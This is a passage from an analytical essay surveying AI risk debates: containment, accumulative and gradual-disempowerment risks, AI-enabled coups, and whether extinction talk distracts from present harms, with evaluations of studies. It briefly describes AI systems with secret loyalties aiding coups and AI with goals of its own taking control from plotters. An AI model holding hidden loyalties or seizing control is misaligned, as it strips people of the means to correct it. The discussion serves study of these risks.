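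Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir depends on light oversight of surveillance technology. But a financial motive doesn't refute Thiel's argument any more than it refutes the AI companies' warnings. Lichtenberg's more damaging objection is that Thiel's theory shuts down debate about regulation. If regulators are serving the Antichrist, there is no point in asking whether a particular rule is well designed. But anyone looking for a third way has to ask that, because a treaty with narrow powers and independent courts is very different from a world police force.

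### When one remedy makes another risk worse

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei makes a similar point in secular terms. He discusses five kinds of risk: AI acting against people on its own, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. He argues that reducing some of these risks could make others worse.

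The image of a path with one danger on each side is too simple, because reducing one danger can increase several others. Taking the time to build AI safely, for example, could let authoritarian states get ahead of democracies. Democracies need AI tools to resist those states, but governments could create tyranny at home by turning the tools on their own citizens. AI-assisted bioterrorism could kill millions, but an overreaction to it could lead to a surveillance state. Public anger over lost jobs and concentrated wealth could make all the other problems harder for governments to solve.

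In January, Amodei proposed denying authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them. This would slow those states down for a few years, and democracies could use their lead to build AI more carefully. The lead would help only if companies in democracies used it to work on safety instead of racing one another. Amodei wanted common standards and regulation to ensure this, but he admitted that US policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals.

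He also wrote that stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. Eight months later he called on the industry to slow down and on democracies to seek an understanding with those same countries. The change wasn't arbitrary, since he had said in January that stronger evidence of danger might justify much stronger action, and in September he pointed to the Hugging Face incident. But anyone planning a course between these risks needs to know roughly how much slowing down is possible, and one of the best-informed people in the industry changed his answer within a year.

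### Whether containment is realistic

*The Coming Wave* begins with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible", and its second-to-last chapter is "Containment Must Be Possible". Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, who reviewed the book for Issues in Science and Technology, find that three-quarters of it supports the first title. They call many of the book's ten proposed steps naive. They think an international AI safety programme would be more like ending poverty, which money and engineering alone have never achieved, than like landing on the moon. They also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* likewise suggests that political inertia and geopolitics may defeat the plan.

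Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, also thinks the threat is overstated. In a review of Suleyman and Bhaskar, Worley complains that they dwell on worst cases such as deep surveillance states and neglect the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. Worley accepts the ten steps as a starting point for discussion but considers most of them unattainable, and notes that Suleyman admits they are nearly impossible.

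Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, writing in Joint Force Quarterly, think Suleyman and Bhaskar are right about the problem but rely too heavily on the nation-state. No single state can contain a technology that almost anyone can use, so they want states to give up some power in order to cooperate. Their options range from modest measures to an international government. Giving up power in this way would make containment more effective, but it also leads towards the world state that Thiel fears.

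Worley has a point that Suleyman exaggerates, because Suleyman can't know that catastrophe or dystopia will come "sooner or later". But the case for a narrow path doesn't depend on certainty. If each outcome has a real chance of happening, governments should consider how much power a safety measure creates as well as how much harm it prevents.

The objection that containment is unrealistic is a reason for pessimism, not for ignoring Suleyman, because if his other premises are right and containment fails, one of the two bad outcomes follows. The best reply to the objection is that even incomplete containment can be worth having. Suleyman says only that the wave can be slowed "for some period of time and in some areas", and he values the extra time this would give.

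Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent. Bostrom observes that only nine states had them 73 years after Hiroshima, partly thanks to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. A world with nine nuclear powers is far from safe, but it is much safer than one with fifty. Those efforts were also easier because plutonium and enriched uranium are so hard to make. Partial containment of AI would be much easier if something essential to building or misusing it were as scarce and as easy to guard.

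## The case that dystopia and catastrophe are one process

Some researchers think dystopia can lead to catastrophe, whereas Suleyman and Harris picture them as dangers on opposite sides of a path. On the first view, surveillance, propaganda, mass unemployment and unaccountable power could weaken a society until it collapses or its people can no longer change its course. Either outcome could be an existential catastrophe, even if no superintelligence ever attacked anyone. If this view is right, people who prioritize present harms and people who prioritize extinction are partly worried about different stages of the same process.

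### Decisive and accumulative risk

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh cites the remark as an example of people separating existential risks from social ones. She thinks the separation is a mistake because social harms can add up to an existential catastrophe.

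Kasirzadeh calls an existential risk decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goal taking over the world's infrastructure. She calls it accumulative if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since each emission does little harm but the total does a great deal. An accumulative catastrophe doesn't require a superintelligence. It can result from many ordinary AI systems damaging different parts of society, because damage to one part leaves the others more exposed.

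Her main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Hackers have turned household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Convincing fakes make it hard to tell whether news, or even a personal message, is real. People who suspect someone is watching them keep their opinions to themselves.

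Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided the public, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

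In August 2003, a power failure cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but most had electricity again within two days. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, recovery from a blackout would be harder because earlier harms have already damaged the institutions that would organise it.

The danger is that failures can make one another more likely. Suppose a grid attack, a financial crash and a breakdown of public order each have a 10% chance of happening in a given period. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If each failure raises the chance of the next to 50%, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. A regulator who studied each risk separately would miss this increase. Kasirzadeh therefore wants monitoring bodies in many sectors to share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks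 to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

### How existing AI could worsen older dangers

AI could also contribute to an existential catastrophe by making older dangers worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gave an early description of these connections a few months before ChatGPT came out. It uses Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but could lead countries to build and use worse weapons.

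Several of the connections Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw start with rivalry between states. A race to develop AI could raise tensions between nuclear powers, tempt governments to develop biological weapons, and encourage developers to neglect safety. Other connections start with social media, where recommendation algorithms help false information spread. Misinformation about vaccines hampered the response to COVID-19, and it could do more damage in a deadlier pandemic. AI might also directly help someone design a pathogen. Surveillance could help a repressive regime become permanent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen find no special connection between AI and natural dangers such as asteroids.

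They present all this as a hypothesis. A causal connection can be real but very small, as their climate change example shows. They cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits more than 35 billion tonnes a year, so adding 1% would take over a million such training runs. Today's largest models use far more energy, but someone still has to measure how much difference they make.

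Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately say little about AI's benefits, though a tool that helps one person design a pathogen may help another design a vaccine. Their map is useful for deciding what to investigate, but we can't use it to determine whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

### A state that no longer needs its workers

A society could also lose control of its future without collapsing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This loss would not require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that plots against people.

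*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interests. One is deliberate, as when people vote, go on strike or boycott a company. The other is that institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and armies need soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that destroys them tends to die out. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilisation serves human interests mostly because it needs people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

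A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers' wages and spending has a strong reason to negotiate with strikers, because a strike that halved those taxes would cost it 40% of its revenue. If AI did most of the work, and taxes on AI companies' profits supplied 95% of the revenue and workers the other 5%, a strike that halved workers' taxes would cost the government only 2.5%.

The government would also have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because educated and healthy workers would no longer bring in much money. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. They also cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive partly because they needed their people's taxes and military service.

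The obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income, could prevent poverty, but it would make people dependent on a state that hardly depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy would serve people only for as long as the state did.

Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft and interpret laws too complex for voters to understand. The companies that paid most of the taxes would have more money to influence those laws and public opinion. If people tried to protest, AI-assisted police might predict the protest and break it up before it grew. The government would lose less by taking away people's rights than it would today.

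In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have little say in what happens. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps this second version as a flowchart from capable AI through lost jobs to unaffordable basic needs. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

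The comparison with oil states suggests that democracy would tend to weaken, but it doesn't prove that democracy would end. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, though it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, and it still needs its workers and taxes them. No country has yet had a government that needs almost none of its people, so the outcome is unknown.

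Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening, competition would make it difficult to stop. A company that kept its human managers could lose to one that didn't, and a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could become weaker than its rivals. They suggest measuring how many decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of important ones and taxing AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get round a rule the more profit it costs them.

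Owning property might not protect people either. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also mentioned kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads. The aristocrats are the better comparison, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and the overthrow of James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

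### Coups with obedient AI

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone planning it, but AI could also help a small group seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who want to take over a country have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to run the ministries, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

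AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. The first is AI openly loyal to one leader, such as military robots that a president has ordered to obey no one else. The second is secret loyalty, which a company executive might build into a model before governments and armies start using it. The third is exclusive access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. A few people with the best models could then do the work of a large organisation without letting anyone else into the plot.

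This complicates the usual aim of making AI obedient, because an obedient system would also be an ideal soldier for a dictator. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities. These measures, unlike those of a surveillance state, limit the people at the top.

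A coup could also lead to loss of control over AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who seized power this way would have to trust their AI systems completely, since they couldn't easily use other people to keep the systems in check. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters would have given them control of the country. Dystopia and loss of control could then have the same cause, because the coup would have removed everyone who could have refused to go along with either.

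Tom Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger of the same size. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he welcomes the point that culture may become more harmful once it no longer has to keep people productive. But he thinks the convincing versions of the argument depend on either misaligned AI or a few people gaining too much power. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, the owners could tell them to invest, lobby and campaign on their behalf, so it is hard to see how *every* human being would lose control.

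Kulveit and colleagues argue that each AI system could follow its instructions while society as a whole moved away from what people want. A chief executive might dislike where the economy was going but be unable to stop it alone, because rivals would carry on. This is a good reply to the idea that obedient AI is enough, but it doesn't fully answer Davidson, because the owners of AI would have the means and a strong reason to cooperate before they lost everything. The disagreement matters less for most other people, who lose their influence whether a few owners end up in charge or nobody does.

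### How well the evidence supports the links

Some evidence supports many of the individual links. False information does spread online, states that live on oil can neglect their citizens, and soldiers' refusals have stopped coups. There is much less evidence that these effects would combine and become irreversible. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need ways to identify dangerous thresholds, simulate how the risks interact and estimate their probability.

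Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that her theory is too complicated to make useful predictions. She argues that the world is complicated, and that a theory that reflects this can help governments decide what to monitor. That is a good reason to collect data, but it doesn't make the scenario more likely. A scenario in which unemployment, disinformation, cyberattacks and war all occur is less probable than any one of them, however well they fit together. She also sees no inherent reason to find an accumulative catastrophe less plausible than a decisive one. She may be right, but the evidence for both could be weak.

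The other objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But a connected world can also recover quickly. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic. Grey and Segerie cite research estimating that a collapse from which no civilisation ever rebuilds is extremely unlikely. The last step of Kasirzadeh's scenario, from a terrible collapse to a permanent one, is therefore its weakest.

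Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), makes a different criticism of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People organise when a technology threatens them, as the Luddites did by breaking textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did by striking in 2023. The same technology also may not disempower people everywhere, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies.

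In the earlier example, each failure raised the chance of the next from 10% to 50%. If people instead responded to each failure by strengthening their defences, and so lowered the chance of the next to 5%, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.025%, a hundred times lower than the 2.5% in that example. Nobody has measured which figures are closer to the truth.

Jedlička overstates how passive people are in the two papers. Kasirzadeh's model allows partial recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution at some length and argue that AI would make both less effective. Jedlička's own examples partly support that argument. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. The Luddites had less, and the government used soldiers to suppress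 them. Resistance may therefore work well while people's labour still matters and badly afterwards, which is a reason to act early. Jedlička also thinks resistance could be dangerous, because a struggle between groups that depend on AI and groups that AI has harmed could cause a major conflict.

### What separates a bad society from a permanent one

If every harm that might contribute to an existential catastrophe counts as an existential risk, the term no longer helps anyone set priorities, because almost anything that lowers trust or raises inequality would qualify. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications and limits the theory to "critically significant" ones, but without a threshold it is hard to say which harms it excludes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's distinction between a risk and a risk factor is more useful, because it prompts people to ask how much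 each factor adds to the risk.

Using "existential" broadly could also harm the people it is meant to help. Someone who loses a job because of biased software has suffered an injustice whether or not it threatens humanity. If officials took that injustice seriously only as a possible step towards extinction, they could ignore it if the link proved weak.

Recoverability is a better dividing line. By that standard, Grey and Segerie count mass unemployment and the failure of democratic institutions as catastrophic but not generally existential. East Germany lasted only about 40 years despite having one of the most intrusive secret police forces in history. Its security forces let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

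Lock-in would mean that people could no longer correct or remove a regime. How close a regime is to lock-in depends on which means of correction remain. People may still be able to vote the government out, withhold their labour, learn what is going on or leave for another country, and soldiers may still be able to refuse to shoot. AI is unusual because it could weaken several of these at once. This possibility makes the argument about disempowerment and coups stronger than the one about collapse, because it explains why recovery might fail. A collapsed society can rebuild if survivors have the knowledge and resources, but people under a stable tyranny may have both and still be unable to act.

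Nobody can know in advance that a regime will be permanent, so lock-in is partly a matter of degree. If a regime has a 3% chance of falling in any given year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance of lasting a century would rise to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The regime still wouldn't be strictly permanent, but people born under it would probably live under it all their lives.

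This also gives a way to rank present harms by their long-term danger, though not by how unjust they are. Courts can still correct an unfair lending system, but they would have much less power over a government whose police and soldiers are machines that obey only the head of state. People who fear extinction and people who fear oppression both have reason to prevent such a government. They will still disagree about how to divide money between screening orders for synthetic DNA and investigating biased software, because those are different problems even if some social harms can end in catastrophe.

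## Whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

A foundation that spends a million dollars on screening DNA orders can't spend the same million on investigating biased software. According to the distraction argument, public attention and lawmakers' time are limited in the same way. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

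The crowding-out argument holds only if the resource in question is limited and present harms get less of it than they would have without the talk of extinction. These conditions may hold for one resource but not another. For example, a newspaper reader can worry about two dangers at once, but a parliament has time to pass only so many bills. The argument therefore needs separate evidence for public concern, research, money and law.

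### The premises of the argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. Together, these effects would distract from the harm AI is doing today. For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

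They find that something else is usually the cause. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. Companies also talked a good deal about present problems. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

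Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument that attention to extinction crowds out present harms, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

Their questions about causes are good, but their version of the argument is easier to refute than it should be because it combines four effects, when a critic needs only one of them to be true. Some of the evidence is also out of date. In September 2026, the heads of several large AI companies put future risks at the centre of public debate, then signed voluntary standards at the White House. That fits two of the four alleged effects, although the companies would have been powerful anyway.

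Swoboda and colleagues also point out that interest in present harms has held steady or grown since 2023. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If lawmakers passed 10 bills on present harms one year and 15 the next, but would have passed 20 had nobody mentioned extinction, then talk of extinction distracted them even though the number of bills rose. Finding out what would have happened otherwise is much easier in an experiment.

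### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another group read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups.

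Participants then judged whether AI could cause various existential risks, present harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, they adjusted their P values to allow for chance results. By convention, an adjusted value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

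| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
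| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but six of the seven rose, mostly by too little to distinguish from chance. The seventh, in the second study, fell by 0.42, narrowly missing the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce this drop, and its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop that large unlikely. Participants in the third study also thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

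This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants didn't have to choose between the dangers when rating them, and a person who gives both eight out of ten may still have time to campaign about only one. The experiments also asked some participants to rank the outcomes and say which AI policies they supported. Those answers would be closer to a real choice, but the article focuses on the three ratings.

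The study is also limited because its control group read nothing. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased software, and the study didn't test the effect of that substitution. Reading five headlines in one sitting can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

The main limitation is that the participants were members of the public, so the experiments can't show how a minister, an editor or a foundation divides a limited budget. In the University of Zurich's article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the title, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

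Extinction may also draw less public attention than other AI risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, they chose the most and least compelling of four random messages, so nobody could rate everything highly.

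Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it was fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so participants weren't indifferent to catastrophe as such. Google searches followed a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" rose only slightly after the May 2023 extinction statement, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

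Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether hearing one message weakens the effect of another, so their study doesn't measure distraction directly. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, which makes their finding more credible. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction, and if campaigners did so, people who fear extinction would be drawing more attention to present harms. They ran the test eleven months before Jacob Coxon's resignation drew so much attention to extinction, and a repeat might give a different result.

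### Research

Among researchers, the worry is that AI safety takes people and prestige away from AI ethics. The two communities do keep apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They classified authors the same way and mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with just one paper.

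They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, but this figure seems to exclude the 51% of researchers in the network whom they class as mixed. By their figures, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own camp. For every 100 links between the camps, that implies about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 links out of 591 make 83.1% without counting any links to mixed researchers.

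According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the camps, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In any network with a few very well-connected people, most chains run through them, so this result is little evidence about the divide.

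A better measure is the percentage of pairs, each with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, that are connected by a chain of at most five links. This was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, so the two groups are separated, but less than the abstract suggests.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of papers rather than their authorship. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, research laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored the 3,536 papers with full text available from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high.

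| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Ignores the other field or mentions it in passing | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Includes both fields' concerns but avoids their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Discusses the disagreements and works on a shared problem | 59 |
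| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's view of the problem | 32 |

The term "disengagement" makes the 95.4% figure sound worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they also count papers that never mention the other field. A paper on fairer lending software, for example, has little reason to discuss superintelligence.

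The scores are also rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the language model was at first modest, at 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. Even so, the 32 confrontational papers make up less than 1% of the total, so the quarrel is much less visible in research papers than in the press. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational.

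Neither study shows that one field is taking anything from the other. Cardiologists and dentists also rarely write papers together, but that isn't evidence that cardiology draws researchers away from dentistry. Evidence of competition would have to show ethics research shrinking, or growing more slowly, because safety research was growing.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) comes closer to testing this, using 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers. Silva and Oduro conclude that safety has overshadowed ethics. But ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, while the conferences nearly tripled in size. The ethics share rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, so safety's extra share must have come from other machine learning research. At the general AI and language conferences, however,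 the ethics share fell to 4.2%, so safety may have displaced some ethics research there.

More safety research also doesn't necessarily mean more research on extinction. Silva and Oduro counted only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers as mainly about AI that schemes, ways to keep AI under control, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most were about what happens inside models, how to make them misbehave, or how to train them to behave well.

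Silva and Oduro have stronger evidence about whose harm counts as a safety problem. About 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 11% of safety papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro usually class work on social bias as ethics, which explains part of the gap. But if governments and funders come to define safety by what safety papers study, work on harm to particular groups could lose support even if no one argues that extinction matters more.

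### Money

The evidence on funding is the thinnest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their analysis, though they suspect it may be a main cause of the hostility between the fields. Swoboda and colleagues note that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving grants after 2023.

Some of those grants grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, about three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on addressing AI's present harms.

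This makes a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but it doesn't rule out slower displacement. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and a few grants from sympathetic donors reveal little about total funding. Whether safety funding displaces other work also depends on where the money comes from. A donor who wants to prevent extinction might never have paid for research on bias, in which case funding safety takes nothing away from it. But a university with one post to fill or a government with a fixed budget for AI research has to choose between the two, so these would be the best places to look for crowding out.

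### Law and regulation

Up to 2024, American policymakers showed little sign that concern about extinction was distracting them from present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite both cases.

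The record has since become more mixed. Newsom signed a California law on the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar one that year. Silva and Oduro treat these laws as signs that politics has turned from present harms to catastrophic ones. But two weeks later Newsom signed another law, which requires safeguards on companion chatbots, so the first plainly didn't end the state's willingness to regulate AI.

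According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues think that is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution.

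Present harms are most clearly missing from the rules that AI companies write for themselves. Many companies have published safety frameworks, which say what dangerous capabilities would lead them to add safeguards to a model or hold it back. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most don't list discrimination as a reason to do either. (NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.) A company could follow such a framework exactly and still release a model that puts Black applicants for housing at a disadvantage.

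Even here, one concern may not have displaced the other. Companies must obey discrimination law whatever their frameworks contain, and without the fear of catastrophe they might not have written frameworks at all.

A single law can also address both present harms and larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these would also help against larger dangers. They admit that lawmakers might stop at a shallow measure such as an age limit. Lawmakers have limited time, but how much the two concerns compete for it depends partly on how lawmakers write the bill.

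### Critical bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging", in which researchers from both fields work on shared problems while being open about their disagreements. They don't ask the two communities to merge or adopt the same philosophy. They also think confrontation can be useful because it can expose whose evidence people treat as authoritative.

One shared problem is whether tests of AI measure what they are supposed to. It came up in about three-quarters of both the ethics and the safety papers outside the disengaged group. An ethics paper argues that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they test. A safety paper finds that a method for detecting whether a model believes a sentence is true may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a word like "not". A bad test could hide discrimination as easily as deception, so both fields would benefit from better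 ways of checking tests.

Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Attempts to remove toxic language from models have made them more biased against marginalised groups. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that toxicity filters and similar measures harm people who speak African American English. Nearly all of these papers treat the problem as one of ethics, although a safety measure caused it. Privacy and robustness can conflict too. One paper proves that building both into a system is harder than building in either alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study these conflicts systematically and find out who is harmed.

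Critical bridging can't settle how much central control over AI is justified. The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models, where safety papers tend to discuss who might misuse them and ethics papers who controls AI and who can afford it. Joint technical research, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope will help, could show how easily people can remove a model's safeguards or how much open access benefits poorer countries. But people could accept those findings and still disagree about whether a small risk of a manufactured pandemic is worse than leaving a few companies in charge of AI.

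Compromise between the two views is therefore most promising on specific projects. A regulator could require independent audits for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and people could support them without agreeing on how likely extinction is. Cooperation is much harder when a decision has to favour one concern over the other, such as whether to ban the open release of the most powerful models, and whoever makes that decision has to judge which danger is greater.

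## How strong the evidence for near-term catastrophe is

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so the evidence that one could happen in the next ten years is indirect. A catastrophe requires a dangerous ability, a person who uses it or an AI system that acts on it unprompted, and defences that fail. These three conditions roughly match the terms in Bengio's calculation. All three are necessary, so strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another.

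### Hacking and cryptography

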